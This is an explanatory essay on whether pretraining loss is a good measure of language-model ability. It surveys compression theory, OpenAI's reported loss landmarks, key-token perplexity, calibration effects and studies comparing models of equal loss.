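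Developers who use small runs to choose between recipes need to know how often they choose the wrong one and how much performance they lose when they do. They can learn this only by also training some of the rejected recipes at a larger size.

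## The case for prediction loss as the common measure of progress

Loss is easier to forecast than test scores, and Pachocki argues that developers should track progress by loss directly. Most techniques in modern AI, Pachocki writes, harness an intelligence that comes from a much simpler process, training a predictor on a very large body of text. This is true even though modern AI can look from a distance like older software, with a separate technique for each ability. If Pachocki is right, the most direct way to measure progress is to measure how well the predictor predicts.

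The argument depends on four premises: that predicting text is equivalent to compressing it, that predicting varied text well requires modelling whatever produced it, that new abilities have appeared as loss fell, and that post-training mostly brings out abilities the model gained in pretraining. The first is a theorem, but the other three are claims about how language models behave and could be wrong.

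### Prediction as compression

A compressor needs 1 bit to store a token to which the model gave a probability of 0.5, and about 6.6 bits to store one at 0.01. These figures come from *Parameter Golf*, leon2k2k2k's account of a contest to build the best language model in six weeks. A model with no knowledge spreads its probability evenly over the 256 possible bytes and needs 8 bits per byte. The baseline model that OpenAI gave the contestants needed 1.22.

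Arithmetic coding is a standard way to achieve these code lengths in practice. Suppose a text has two tokens, and the model gives the first a probability of 0.5 and the second 0.01. The encoder divides the range from 0 to 1 among all possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities. It keeps the slice for the actual first token, which is 0.5 wide, then divides that slice among the possible second tokens in the same way and keeps the slice for the actual second token, which is 0.005 wide. Any number in this final slice identifies the whole text, and writing one down takes about $-\log_2 0.005 = 7.6$ bits, the sum of the two tokens' code lengths. The receiver decodes the text by using the same model to divide the range in the same way and finding which slice contains the number. Greene (2026), in *Compression and Intelligence*, puts the overhead at a couple of bits for a long text.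 Conversely, a compressor that stores a text in $b$ bits implicitly gives it a probability of about $2^{-b}$.

The receiver needs the model as well as the compressed file, so a strict accounting includes the model's size. Otherwise a program that contained the text could "compress" it to nothing. *tufazip* (He, 2026) compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 million bytes, including the decoder and the starting parameters, or about 0.84 bits per byte. The program starts from a small trained model that takes up 4.33 megabytes and keeps learning as it works through the file. The decoder repeats the same learning, so the full model's 163 million parameters don't have to be sent with the file. When submitted in September 2026, tufazip took second place on a text compression benchmark that has run for more than 20 years.

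But nobody would expect tufazip to fix a software bug. The theorem establishes only that loss and compressed size are the same quantity in different units. The link to intelligence has to come from what a model must learn to predict varied text it has never seen.

### What a predictor has to learn

Suppose a model must predict what follows `assert median([3, 9, 4]) ==` in a code file. If it has learned only that a single digit usually comes next, it might give the right digit, 4, a probability of 0.1, for a loss of 3.3 bits. If it can work out the median, it might give 4 a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.014 bits. Memorising common phrases would not help, because this list may never have appeared before. The same goes for the last line of a proof or the diagnosis at the end of a case report. To keep lowering its loss on such text, a model must eventually learn something about the subject.

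Pachocki told the journal Nature, as The Decoder reported, that pretraining builds a "world model", a kind of internal map of reality without any conscious structure or timeline. The team behind OpenAI's GPT-4.5 took a similar view, according to Weights & Biases, a company that sells machine-learning tools. The team thought that a model that predicts unseen data well has discovered structure in the data, so it preferred loss to task benchmarks.

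The theoretical support for this view comes from Solomonoff induction, a mathematical ideal of prediction. The ideal predictor weights every computer program that would output the data so far by $2^{-\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the program's length in bits, so the shortest programs count most. If a program of length $K$ generates the data, this predictor needs at most about $K$ more bits to encode the data than someone who knew that program from the start, however long the data continue. In this sense, good compression amounts to finding what produced the data. But no computer can run the full procedure, and training a neural network is at best a rough approximation to it.

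The premise is most secure for a model whose loss is close to the lowest possible, because such a model must have learned almost everything predictable in the text, including the medians. A model with a higher loss can still lower it in many other ways, such as by learning how a company's programmers lay out their code. Lines that require a median are rare, so the model may learn to compute medians late.

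### The losses OpenAI reported

Pachocki's landmarks, all approximate, come from OpenAI's fixed set of its own held-out code. The table adds the equivalent perplexities and bits per token.

| Landmark | Loss (nats per token) | Perplexity | Bits per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 1.43 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 1.31 |
| Recent models | below 0.80 | below 2.23 | below 1.15 |
| Groundbreaking results in mathematics begin | 0.76 | 2.14 | 1.10 |
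| Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | 0.98–1.01 |

These small differences add up over a text. GPT-4 and the model at 0.76 differ by 0.15 nats per token, or 15 nats over a 100-token function, so the newer model typically gives the actual code a probability about 3 million times higher.

A small change in average loss can also hide a large change on a few tokens. If a model gives a token a probability of 0.5 where an older model gave it 0.01, its loss on that token is 3.9 nats lower. About four such tokens in every hundred would account for the entire gap of 0.15. If those tokens determine whether a program works, a modest fall in loss could accompany a very large gain in ability, but the average does not show which tokens improved.

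The order of events fits Pachocki's account, since the mathematical results came from a model with a lower loss than its predecessors. But the sequence is short, and it comes from one company that was changing its post-training over the same years. Loss also fell unevenly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differ little in loss, although they are almost three years apart, and that the recent improvement began with GPT-5.3. METR, which evaluates AI models, calculated that loss has fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than before. Few users would describe GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 as similar in ability, so many new abilities also appeared while loss barely changed.

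### Compression and test scores across many models

*Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides broader evidence, comparing 31 public models on 12 benchmarks of knowledge, coding and mathematics. All the models are now old, and the largest had 72 billion parameters. For each area, the researchers collected roughly 100 million characters of matching text: web pages for knowledge, GitHub code for coding and mathematics preprints for mathematics. They used the most recent text available to reduce the chance that the models had trained on it, and they gave every model a context of 1,900 tokens.

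The average benchmark score rose almost in a straight line as bits per character fell. The correlation was −0.93, and scores typically differed from the line by 3.1 percentage points. Within each area the correlation was about −0.95. Earlier studies had mostly compared models from a single series, which share a tokenizer and training data. The models here came from many organisations and included two with unusual architectures, which also fell close to the line.

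This is good evidence that loss can rank very different base models, but weaker evidence that lowering the loss raises ability. Models with more parameters and more training data tend to have both lower loss and higher scores, so the two would be correlated even if neither affected the other. A developer who lowers the loss in some other way, such as by changing the mix of training text, can't assume that the same relationship between loss and scores will hold.

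The correlation also depends on how much the models' losses vary. If they had varied only a third as much, with the same scatter of 3.1 points around the line, the correlation would have been about −0.64. Competing frontier models often have closer losses than the models in this study.

The coding result did not hold in its original form for newer models. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (Xuyang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) found no clear correlation between compression and scores for several modern code models on the three Python tests that Huang and colleagues had used. One reason was that base models often answer in a format that the marking software cannot read. On one benchmark, the software extracted nothing from 136 of the responses by StarCoder2-3B, a small code model. Brief training on format reduced that number to 1.

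Xuyang and colleagues gave all their models this format training, using 4,995 examples chosen to add no new knowledge, and tested them on a wider range of tasks, including explaining and repairing code. A strong correlation returned, this time between loss and the logarithm of the score (−0.956). This means that equal falls in loss multiply the score by the same factor. If one fall takes a model from 20 points to 30, another of the same size takes it from 30 to 45. Xuyang and colleagues suggest that the earlier straight line was one end of this curve. They chose the logarithm after comparing its fit with that of a straight line, so −0.956 somewhat overstates how well loss would have predicted the scores in advance.

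### Drawing out what pretraining put in

The format training is a small example of Pachocki's last premise. The models could already write the code, and a small amount of further training made that ability visible. Pachocki describes reasoning models similarly. Reinforcement learning develops their chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) recalls that a mid-2023 OpenAI research project produced the first results that made the company confident it could scale up such training. Pachocki describes the training as "unlocking the capability of pretrained models" to form their own chains of thought.

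This would explain why GPT-5.2 could be so much more capable than GPT-4 at nearly the same loss. On this view, base models at GPT-4's level already had abilities that OpenAI took years to draw out. Pachocki also reports that with better pretraining, OpenAI's models have become much smarter even without verbalised reasoning. We would expect this if pretraining supplies the underlying ability.

The problem with "unlocking" is that it can explain almost any result. Whatever a model learns to do in post-training, someone can say it had the ability all along. A fairer test would give base models with different losses the same post-training and check whether the better predictors perform better afterwards. If the premise is true, loss measures what a model could do after the right further training, which may be far from what it can do when OpenAI measures it.

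### Practical advantages

Someone who doubts the theory might still prefer loss to benchmarks, because benchmarks stop distinguishing well between models once many score highly. Many of the models that Huang and colleagues tested scored above 80% on HellaSwag, the test of choosing a sensible continuation, and the researchers suspect this is why its scores no longer separated the models well. Loss can keep registering improvement until it reaches its lowest possible value, whatever that is.

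Benchmarks also leak into training data. Huang and colleagues looked for leaks by checking the least probable tokens in each question, since a model that gives even these a high probability has likely seen the question before. The check suggested that Alibaba's Qwen models had trained on practice questions from two mathematics benchmarks, and possibly on the actual test questions from one of them. The Qwen models scored above the line in mathematics, and the researchers left them out of that fit. Loss was arguably the more reliable measure here, because it can be computed on private code such as OpenAI's, which seldom leaks, or on text written after a model finished training, which can't have been in its training data.

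The drawback of a private set is that outsiders cannot inspect it. Xuyang and colleagues excluded model-written code from their test text because it can favour particular families of models. A company whose models help write its codebase faces the same risk, since newer models might predict that code well partly because it resembles their own output.

The most ambitious claim for loss is that it covers abilities nobody has thought to test. A benchmark covers only the abilities its designers chose, whereas any skill that helps predict a large and varied body of text lowers the loss at least slightly. But loss reflects a skill only if the text contains problems that the skill helps predict. When Huang and colleagues compared models' scores on knowledge benchmarks with how well they compressed GitHub code, or scores on mathematics benchmarks with compression of ordinary web pages, the correlation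 was much weaker than when the text matched the subject of the benchmark. OpenAI's published loss figures come from code alone, so they are probably a better guide to ability in programming than in medicine or law.

Loss also captures improvements in training methods that a count of computation does not, because a better method lowers the loss even if the amount of computation stays the same. Tenobrus, a METR staff member whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers loss a much better basis for pacing AI development than compute alone, because much of the recent acceleration appears to come from using compute more efficiently.

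### What Pachocki concedes

Pachocki would combine loss with other measurements in any common limits on development. One reason is that chain-of-thought reasoning does not reduce a model's perplexity, even when it lets the finished model solve much harder problems. A chart of loss leaves out most of OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025, which Mowshowitz concludes came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, apart from the larger size of GPT-4.5.

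OpenAI also acknowledges that its held-out set is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the shape of the published curve is an artefact of measurement, which Mowshowitz doubts but does not rule out. The set's size may matter less than it seems. Huang and colleagues found that about 3 million characters were enough for a stable correlation with knowledge benchmarks, and because OpenAI scores every model on the same text, an unusually easy or difficult passage affects all of them. But a larger sample of the same codebase would not make the measure broader.

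In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki also acknowledges how poorly anyone understands these systems, calling AI "grown more than designed" and describing large training runs as experiments whose results sometimes surprise OpenAI. Current methods generally improve abilities that are easy to measure faster than those that are hard to quantify. As models overtake people in more areas, it also becomes harder to tell exactly how capable they are.

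Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long written about the dangers of advanced AI, responded to OpenAI's chart that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. OpenAI could forecast GPT-4's loss before the run had produced any results, but no one said beforehand that important mathematics would begin at about 0.76. Pachocki has at least made a forecast for the range from 0.68 to 0.70, but it can be tested only if someone writes down which abilities count as transformative before a model reaches that range.

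Yudkowsky's point does little to weaken the case for ranking base models by loss, because a ranking doesn't require knowing what each model can do. But it is a serious problem for anyone who wants to choose a safe stopping point on the loss curve, because they need to know which dangerous abilities appear at slightly lower loss.

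## The case that an average prediction score misses important abilities

Loss is an average over all tokens, so it can stay almost the same even when a model gets much better at predicting the few tokens that an ability depends on. This may be one reason why nobody could say which abilities would appear at which loss. Critics of loss conclude that developers have to test abilities directly.

In *What is Wrong with Perplexity for Long-context Language Modeling?*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2024) made this argument about long documents, where perplexity is a poor guide to test scores. They thought that either log-probability was a flawed measure or "the averaged tokens are not representative enough", and argued for the second explanation. If they are right, developers can make loss a better measure by averaging over better-chosen tokens, which would not help if log-probability itself were flawed.

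### Splitting the loss by kind of token

Sort the tokens of a held-out text into kinds, such as punctuation, variable names and the results of calculations. The loss is then a weighted sum,

$$L = \sum_k w_k L_k,$$

where $w_k$ is the share of tokens of kind $k$ and $L_k$ is the average loss on them.

Suppose an ability depends on 1% of the tokens, and a new model lowers the loss on them from 1.1 nats to 0.1, which typically raises the probability it gives the right token from 33% to 90%. The average loss falls by only 0.01 nats. But if a task requires 20 such tokens in a row, the chance of getting them all right rises from $e^{-20 \times 1.1}$, about 3 in 10 billion, to $e^{-20 \times 0.1}$, about 14%.

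If the new model instead improves only on the other 99% of tokens, by about 0.01 nats each, the average again falls by 0.01, but the chance of completing the task is still 3 in 10 billion. A developer who sees only the average cannot tell these two models apart. Pachocki gives OpenAI's losses to two decimal places, so 0.01 is the smallest change those figures can show.

A share of 1% is realistic for some abilities. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) found that 1.42% of the tokens in long government reports were easy for a reference model to predict with the whole text but much harder without the distant parts.

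The example assumes that a model can get better at predicting the decisive tokens without getting better or worse at predicting the rest. Whether this happens in real models is an empirical question.

### Recall and the choice of architecture

In *Zoology*, Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues (2023) found that a small group of tokens explained most of a difference in loss between two kinds of language model. They trained 17 small models, with up to 1.4 billion parameters, to compare attention with gated convolutions. Attention, the central mechanism of the Transformer architecture behind most language models, calculates from the text itself how much weight to give each earlier token. A gated convolution combines earlier tokens using filters that don't depend on the text, which takes less computation on long inputs.

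Arora and colleagues separated out the tokens that a model could predict by recalling something from earlier in the same passage. If a passage has explained that "Hakuna Matata" means "no worries" and later repeats "Hakuna Matata means no", a model can predict "worries" by recalling the earlier phrase. They counted a token as a recall token if it completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the passage but at most 1,250 times in the training data. The limit excludes pairs such as "of the", which a model may have memorised during training.

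Recall tokens made up 6.4% of the text but accounted for 82% of the average gap in loss between gated convolutions and attention. The table compares an attention model with 125 million parameters to Hyena, a gated convolution model with 158 million. Losses are in nats per token.

| Tokens | Attention | Hyena |
|---|---|---|
| All | 2.40 | 2.45 |
| Recall | 0.77 | 1.61 |
| Other | 2.52 | 2.51 |

The overall gap was only 0.05, but on recall tokens the attention model typically gave the right answer a probability of 46%, while Hyena gave it 20%. Hyena was marginally better on all other tokens. Even with 1.4 billion parameters, a Hyena model was worse at recall than an attention model with 70 million.

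This supports the view that averages hide abilities, but it also shows that direct tests can miss them too. Gated convolutions had already solved artificial recall exercises perfectly. Those exercises required recalling one item per input, at a fixed position, from a vocabulary often smaller than 50 tokens, whereas real text requires many recalls at varying distances, from a vocabulary of many thousands. The researchers found the weakness by splitting the loss on real text by kind of token. They then built hybrid models that added a sparse form of attention, which closed up to 97.4% of the gap.

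### Long documents

*A Comprehensive Survey on Long Context Language Modeling* (2025) reports that perplexity on short texts is a good guide to scores on short tasks, but that the relationship is much weaker for long texts. Fang and colleagues looked for the reason using LongEval, a test in which a model must find a number in a long list. Most of the expected answer repeats the question, and only the number depends on the list. As they varied the length of the list, perplexity on the number closely tracked accuracy, but perplexity on the other words did not.

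Ordinary text has no labels showing which tokens depend on distant passages. Fang and colleagues found them by having a reference model score each token $x$ twice, once with all the preceding text and once with only the most recent 4,096 tokens. They took the difference,

$$\text{gain}(x) = \ln P(x \mid \text{all preceding text}) - \ln P(x \mid \text{recent text only}).$$

To count as a key token, a token must have a gain above 2, meaning that the distant text makes it at least 7.4 times as probable. The reference model must also give it a probability above 13.5% with the full text, which excludes tokens that are hard to predict even with that text. On LongEval, a classifier using these two quantities separated answer tokens from the rest with 98.2% accuracy.

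Fang and colleagues then measured various models' perplexity on 50 government reports, both on all tokens and on key tokens alone. The table shows how each measure correlates with scores on three long-text benchmarks. A good measure would have a correlation close to −1, because lower perplexity should go with higher scores.

| Measure | LongBench | LongEval | RULER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary perplexity | −0.11 | 0.31 | 0.33 |
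| Key-token perplexity | −0.96 | −0.86 | −0.84 |

The result held when an 8-billion-parameter model replaced the 72-billion-parameter reference model, but not when each model served as its own reference, because a model that uses distant text poorly cannot identify the tokens that depend on it.

A correlation doesn't show that better prediction of key tokens produces the ability, so the researchers' training experiment is useful additional evidence. The researchers trained Llama 2 7B on long books, giving extra weight to tokens that were easier to predict with distant text. After 200 steps, the model scored 46% on LongEval and 49.7 on RULER, compared with 24% and 42.7 after ordinary training. On LongBench, which has a wider range of tasks, it gained only 1.3 points. The extra weight clearly helped the model find items in a long text, but there is less evidence that it helped with much else.

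Key-token perplexity has practical limits too. *Rethinking the Role of Efficient Attention in Hybrid Architectures* (2026) left out texts with fewer than 10 key tokens because they often gave unstable results. Perplexity on tokens chosen for one ability may also predict another poorly. *Effective Reasoning Chains Reduce Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2026) compared short ways of writing out reasoning. Key-token perplexity had rank correlations of about 0.6 with how well each way worked, while ordinary perplexity reached 0.82.

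The models that Fang and colleagues compared came from different developers and differed in many ways. In *Cracks in the Foundation*, Bertsch, Soldaini and colleagues (2026) ran a more controlled experiment, training 26 models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on the same text, in the same order, with the same tokenizer. The models differed in four design choices, such as whether some layers were limited to nearby tokens, and every option came from a well-known family of open models. After further training on long texts, their scores on HELMET, a long-text benchmark, ranged from 29.9 to 56.4.

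Pretraining loss explained only 29% of the variation in these scores. Perplexity on most of the 11 held-out texts explained no more. The best of them, a sample of Wikipedia articles, explained 39%, while academic writing and code explained at most 20%. A count of the four harmful design choices in each model explained 67%. Key-token perplexity, measured after the long-text training, agreed closely with the benchmarks.

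The models' average result on 16 ordinary benchmarks before the long-text training explained only 17% of the variation in their long-text performance. The models performed so similarly on short text that no short-text measure could distinguish them well. Developers had to give a design some long-text training and then test it on long documents to learn how well it would handle them.

Speech models provide a similar example. *On the Fallacy of Global Token Perplexity in Spoken Language Model Evaluation* (2026) replaced average perplexity with several other measures, which agreed better with human ratings. The gap between the best model and human speech also looked much smaller on the new measures.

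### Uneven gains from more compute

In both Zoology and the 26-model experiment, the hidden differences came from architecture. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, asked whether more compute also benefits some kinds of text more than others when the design stays the same. They trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, and increased the compute a hundredfold. For any two kinds of text, they fitted the ratio of the losses to compute $C$:

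$$\frac{L_1}{L_2} = \gamma\, C^{\Delta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ reflects the initial gap. If $L_1$ is the higher loss, the gap narrows with compute when $\Delta$ is negative and widens when $\Delta$ is positive.

Gaps in loss between academic subjects narrowed. On one dataset, loss on humanities questions in the MMLU benchmark started 29% above loss on science and technology questions and ended within 5% of it. On another, the gap shrank from 21% to 12%. These results do not support the expectation that models would become ever more specialised in technical subjects.

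As compute increased, the gap with American English narrowed for Canadian English and stayed roughly constant for Singaporean English, but it widened for Nigerian and Sri Lankan English by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points with each tenfold increase. On one dataset, Nigerian and Singaporean English started within a point of each other, but at the largest compute budget Nigerian English was about 5% behind American English and Singaporean English was about 2% behind. Varieties with more speakers online generally improved faster.

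Loss still fell for every variety, so the average did not hide a decline in performance on any of them. It hid only small differences in the rate of improvement, much smaller than in the worked example, where one kind of token improves and the rest do not change.

### Confident mistakes in a long text

In *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, a Google DeepMind paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026) proved that averaging can hide complete failure. Their proof concerns the simple task of copying a string of zeros and ones exactly. It builds on an earlier theorem that, in Transformers with the usual ways of encoding position, changing a small enough fraction of the symbols in a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities.

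Suppose a model copies a string of $N$ zeros correctly and confidently, however large $N$ is. When $N$ is large, changing the last zero to a one alters so little of the input that the model's probabilities hardly move, so it outputs all zeros again and gets the copy wrong. Its loss is high on the last symbol, but the average divides that loss by $N$, so the average loss stays low.

If the model gives each 0 a probability of 0.999 and the final 1 a probability of 0.001, its loss is 0.001 nats on each 0 and 6.9 nats on the 1. The average is 0.008 nats for a string of 1,000 symbols and 0.002 for a string of 10,000. That loss is almost perfect, yet the model will get the final 1 wrong every time if it always outputs its most probable symbol. Training minimises the same average, so as the strings get longer, it puts less and less pressure on the model to correct the failed copy.

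The researchers saw this pattern in a small Transformer trained on strings of up to 16 symbols, and less cleanly in Google's general language model Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two strings converged while the probability of the correct final symbol fell sharply.

The theorem guarantees that such failures exist for any model that meets its conditions, but it does not establish how common they are or how long a string must be before they begin. It is therefore weak evidence that averages mislead in everyday use. Veličković and colleagues also accept that key-token perplexity would not necessarily have this problem, because it averages over far fewer tokens.

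### Accuracy and confidence

However, they disagree with Fang and colleagues' view that the choice of tokens is the whole problem. Even on a single token, loss depends on confidence as well as accuracy. This difficulty arises even with only two options, so it is separate from how a model divides probability among several wrong answers.

Take a set of yes-or-no questions. A model answers a share $a$ of them correctly and always gives its chosen answer the same probability, $c$. Its loss is

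$$L = -a \ln c - (1-a)\ln(1-c).$$

The table shows the loss for three made-up models.

| Model | Accuracy | Confidence | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 80% | 0.50 |
| B | 85% | 99% | 0.70 |
| C | 100% | 60% | 0.51 |

Model A is the least accurate but has the lowest loss. Model B makes fewer mistakes than A, but each has a loss of 4.6 nats because the model assigned such a high probability to the wrong answer. Model C makes no mistakes, but its loss is higher than A's because it assigns too little probability to the correct answers.

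Veličković and colleagues draw equal-perplexity curves, which join combinations of accuracy and confidence that give the same loss. The curve through model A shows that a model with 99% confidence needs about 89% accuracy to match A's loss. Any model with that confidence and an accuracy between 80% and 89% answers more questions correctly than A but has a worse loss.

For a given accuracy, a model's loss is lowest when its confidence equals its accuracy. If every model were calibrated this way and did better than chance, ranking them by loss would give the same order as ranking them by accuracy. The two rankings can therefore disagree only if some models are overconfident or underconfident, so in practice it matters how often that happens.

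Researchers trained a small Transformer to report whether a string contains an odd or even number of ones, and tested versions saved throughout training. On strings of the lengths used in training, loss predicted performance closely, with a correlation of −0.94. On strings of 128 symbols, eight times longer than any in training, the correlation was positive, so versions with higher loss tended to perform better. The most accurate version had one of the worst losses and was among the most confident.

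Transformers are known to struggle to extend this task to longer strings, so the reversal may be unusually severe. Still, it suggests that loss is safest to use on held-out text that resembles the training data, as a company's private code probably does. Loss is less safe to use for research problems unlike anything in the training data, which is where people most want to know what a new model can do.

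### Whether the parts improve together

Someone who favours loss as a measure can accept this arithmetic and reply that, across broad data, predictions on different kinds of text usually improve together. If so, the average is a reasonable guide to each kind, and even to an ability that depends on 1% of tokens.

There is good evidence for this reply. In Zoology, increasing Hyena from 158 million to 358 million parameters lowered its loss from 1.61 to 1.34 on recall tokens and from 2.51 to 2.38 on other tokens. Held and colleagues found that more compute lowered loss in every subject and every variety of English they examined. Ivanov got similar results for recent open models whether he measured perplexity on code, web text or a mixture.

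Distant text improves predictions for more tokens than the work on key tokens might suggest. *What Kinds of Tokens Benefit from Distant Text?* (2024) doubled the amount of context that models could use. Predictions improved for more than 40% of tokens in almost all settings, and more tokens improved than worsened in every setting. A few tokens may gain a lot from distant text while many others gain a little, so a model that uses it better should usually have a lower average loss too.

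But most of this evidence comes from making similar models larger or giving them more context. The clearest exceptions come from changing the architecture or testing a model on inputs longer than those it was trained on. The reply is strong for a developer scaling up one design, and weaker for comparisons between companies or across several years, when designs change. It is weakest when the score is used to set limits on AI development, the use whose drawbacks Kaplan lists, because a single ability that departs from the average could be the one that matters.

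Splitting the loss by kind of token would help, but someone first has to decide which tokens matter. Fang and colleagues could do this for long documents because they knew which ability they were looking for. For an ability nobody has thought of, the overall average may be the only loss available, and it weights that ability only by its share of the text.

An experiment could decide between the two views. Researchers would sort held-out text into kinds before seeing any test scores, then check whether the losses on each kind predict scores on new tests better than the average loss does. The models would have to differ in architecture and training data as well as size. If the separate losses added almost nothing, the average would be good enough. If they distinguished strong models from weak ones with the same average, developers should publish them. If neither predicted the scores well, researchers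 would have to test abilities directly.

OpenAI could run a similar test on the 13 models whose losses METR analysed. It would compare loss on tokens that complete a difficult proof step with loss on the rest of the text, as the models approached the average loss of 0.76 at which Pachocki says groundbreaking mathematics began. A steady fall in both would support using the average. If loss on the proof steps dropped sharply while the average barely moved, the average would have been little help in predicting the improvement.

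## Do models with equal loss have equal abilities?

Comparing base models by loss works well only if models with the same loss can do roughly the same things, however their developers built them. Researchers test this by changing one thing about a model, such as its size or its training data, and comparing test scores at equal loss.

Two training runs seldom end on the same loss, so researchers often save versions of each model during training and plot each version's test score against its loss. If the curves for the two models coincide, whatever was changed between them affected ability only through its effect on loss. If one curve is higher, the model it belongs to has more ability at the same loss.

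### Models of different sizes

The best evidence that equal loss means equal ability comes from models that differ only in size and in how much text they trained on. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested versions saved during training on 12 benchmarks. On each benchmark, the scores of all three models fell on a single curve when plotted against loss. The correlation between loss and score was −0.99 on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, and −0.87 on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. A small model needs more text than a large one to reach a given loss, but then scores about as well.

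The pattern held for 28 smaller models, each trained from scratch on between 33 billion and 500 billion tokens. It also appeared in Meta's published graphs for its LLaMA models, except that early in training the 65-billion-parameter model scored worse than smaller models at the same loss. Du and colleagues think smoothing in the graphs may explain this.

On eight of the 12 benchmarks, scores improved steadily from the start of training. The other four were MMLU, GSM8K and two Chinese tests of the same kinds. On these, every model stayed at the level of guessing until its loss fell to about 2.2. Du and colleagues therefore define an emergent ability as one that is absent at higher losses and present at lower ones:

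$$\text{score above chance} = \begin{cases} f(L) & \text{if } L < \eta \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $\eta$ is the threshold, and $f(L)$ rises as the loss falls.

Since such jumps can come from marking answers simply right or wrong, they also scored the two multiple-choice exams with the Brier score, where lower is better. Giving each option on a four-option question a probability of 25%, which takes no knowledge of the answer, scores 0.75, because $0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2 = 0.75$. Before the loss reached 2.2, Brier scores improved but got no better than 0.75, because the models were becoming less confident in wrong answers without learning which answers were right.

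The threshold of 2.2 applies to one mixture of text and one tokenizer, so it can't be compared with OpenAI's 0.76, which is a loss on code. The result supports Pachocki's view that some abilities appear at particular losses. It also supports Yudkowsky's objection, because nobody could have located the threshold by extrapolating the flat scores at higher losses.

### Different training procedures

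Du and colleagues used one training algorithm throughout. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, found that the algorithm can affect a model's abilities even when loss is equal. They generated artificial text from known statistical rules, which let them calculate the lowest possible loss, and trained models until their loss was close to that minimum. Most of these models filled in missing words instead of predicting the next one. They then trained a simple classifier on each model's internal representations of a sentence to identify a hidden property, such as the grammatical category of one of the sentence's parts.

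Models with nearly equal loss differed in accuracy for three reasons. Training for longer after the loss had stopped falling raised accuracy by 1.6 points on one dataset and 4.0 on another. Larger models were 2.0 to 6.9 points more accurate than smaller ones. The researchers also trained a model with an algorithm designed to harm its test results without raising its loss. The table compares this model with an ordinary model and with a lookup table that contains only the true probabilities.

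| Model | Loss | Accuracy on task A (%) | Accuracy on task B (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.204 | 89.9 | 49.2 |
| Harmful training | 3.206 | 83.1 | 42.3 |
| Lookup table | 3.196 | 71.2 | 39.7 |

The lookup table has the best possible loss but the lowest accuracy, so an ordinary model's representations evidently contain something useful that the correct probabilities alone do not.

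Liu and colleagues explain the differences by flatness. Many settings of a model's parameters give the same minimal loss. A setting is flat if small changes to the parameters barely raise the loss, and sharp if they raise it quickly. The researchers measured sharpness by the trace of the Hessian, which adds up the curvature of the loss along every parameter. The trace was 8.0 for an ordinary model and 19.3 for the deliberately harmed one, whose accuracy on a third task was 5.5 points lower.

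Ordinary training tends to find flat settings because the parameters keep moving even at the minimum. Each step uses a small random batch of text, and because text is partly unpredictable, every batch still pushes the parameters a little. These pushes are largest where the curvature is greatest, and Liu and colleagues proved that they add up to a slow drift toward flatter settings. Longer training allows more time for this drift, and a larger model has more settings available. Liu and colleagues also proved that, in a toy language of matching brackets, the flattest solution counts the brackets, whereas sharper ones can in effect memorise the answers.

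The advantage of larger models at equal loss seems to contradict the findings of Du and colleagues, who reply that the theory applies only near the lowest possible loss and that large language models are generally far from it. The two groups also measured different things. Du and colleagues prompted their models without further training. The other group found differences in what a classifier could extract from the models' representations, which has more to do with what post-training can add. Models at the minimum loss would complete text like their training text in almost the same way, because they give it almost the same probabilities.

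More recently, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found unequal scores in prompted models trained on real text. In *Nexus*, they trained pairs of models that differed only in the optimizer, the procedure that uses the loss on each batch to update the parameters. The table shows two models with 3 billion parameters, one trained with the standard optimizer AdamW and the other with AdamW plus an addition called Nexus.

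| | AdamW | AdamW with Nexus |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining loss | 1.606 | 1.602 |
| GSM8K (%) | 44.0 | 59.0 |
| MATH500, harder mathematics (%) | 32.0 | 40.0 |
| HumanEval, coding (%) | 43.0 | 47.0 |
| MMLU, academic subjects (%) | 47.8 | 48.9 |
| GPQA, graduate-level science (%) | 32.8 | 29.6 |
| Average of eight benchmarks (%) | 37.1 | 40.3 |

The idea behind Nexus is that a training set mixes many sources, each with its own best parameter setting. A model can reach a given average loss by settling between best settings that lie far apart, or by finding a region where they lie close together. If each source's loss is a simple quadratic curve, the expected loss on a new task of the same kind is

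$$L_{\text{new}} = L_{\text{train}} + \frac{a}{K}\sigma^2,$$

where $K$ is the number of sources, $a$ is the curvature and $\sigma^2$ is the spread of the best settings. Of two models with the same training loss, the one with the smaller spread should therefore do better on new tasks. Nexus reduces the spread by favouring updates that help on several batches at once. The extra term shrinks as the number of sources grows, so only experiments can show whether the effect is large enough to matter.

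The gap of 0.004 in loss is too small to explain Nexus's higher scores. Another optimizer, Muon, lowered the loss by 0.029 and raised average accuracy by 2.3 points. At that rate, a gap of 0.004 would correspond to about 0.3 points, but Nexus raised accuracy by 3.2. Chen and colleagues also tested Nexus at several strengths. The weakest had the lowest loss, 1.598, but its average accuracy was 38.2%, compared with 40.2% for the strength they chose, which had a loss of 1.602.

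The 15-point gain on GSM8K is unusually large, though. Between two models with 1 billion parameters and the same loss of 1.826, the gain was 2 points on GSM8K and 1.7 on average. The improvement at 3 billion parameters also showed up in loss on more relevant text, with average loss on the benchmarks themselves falling from 1.633 to 1.601.

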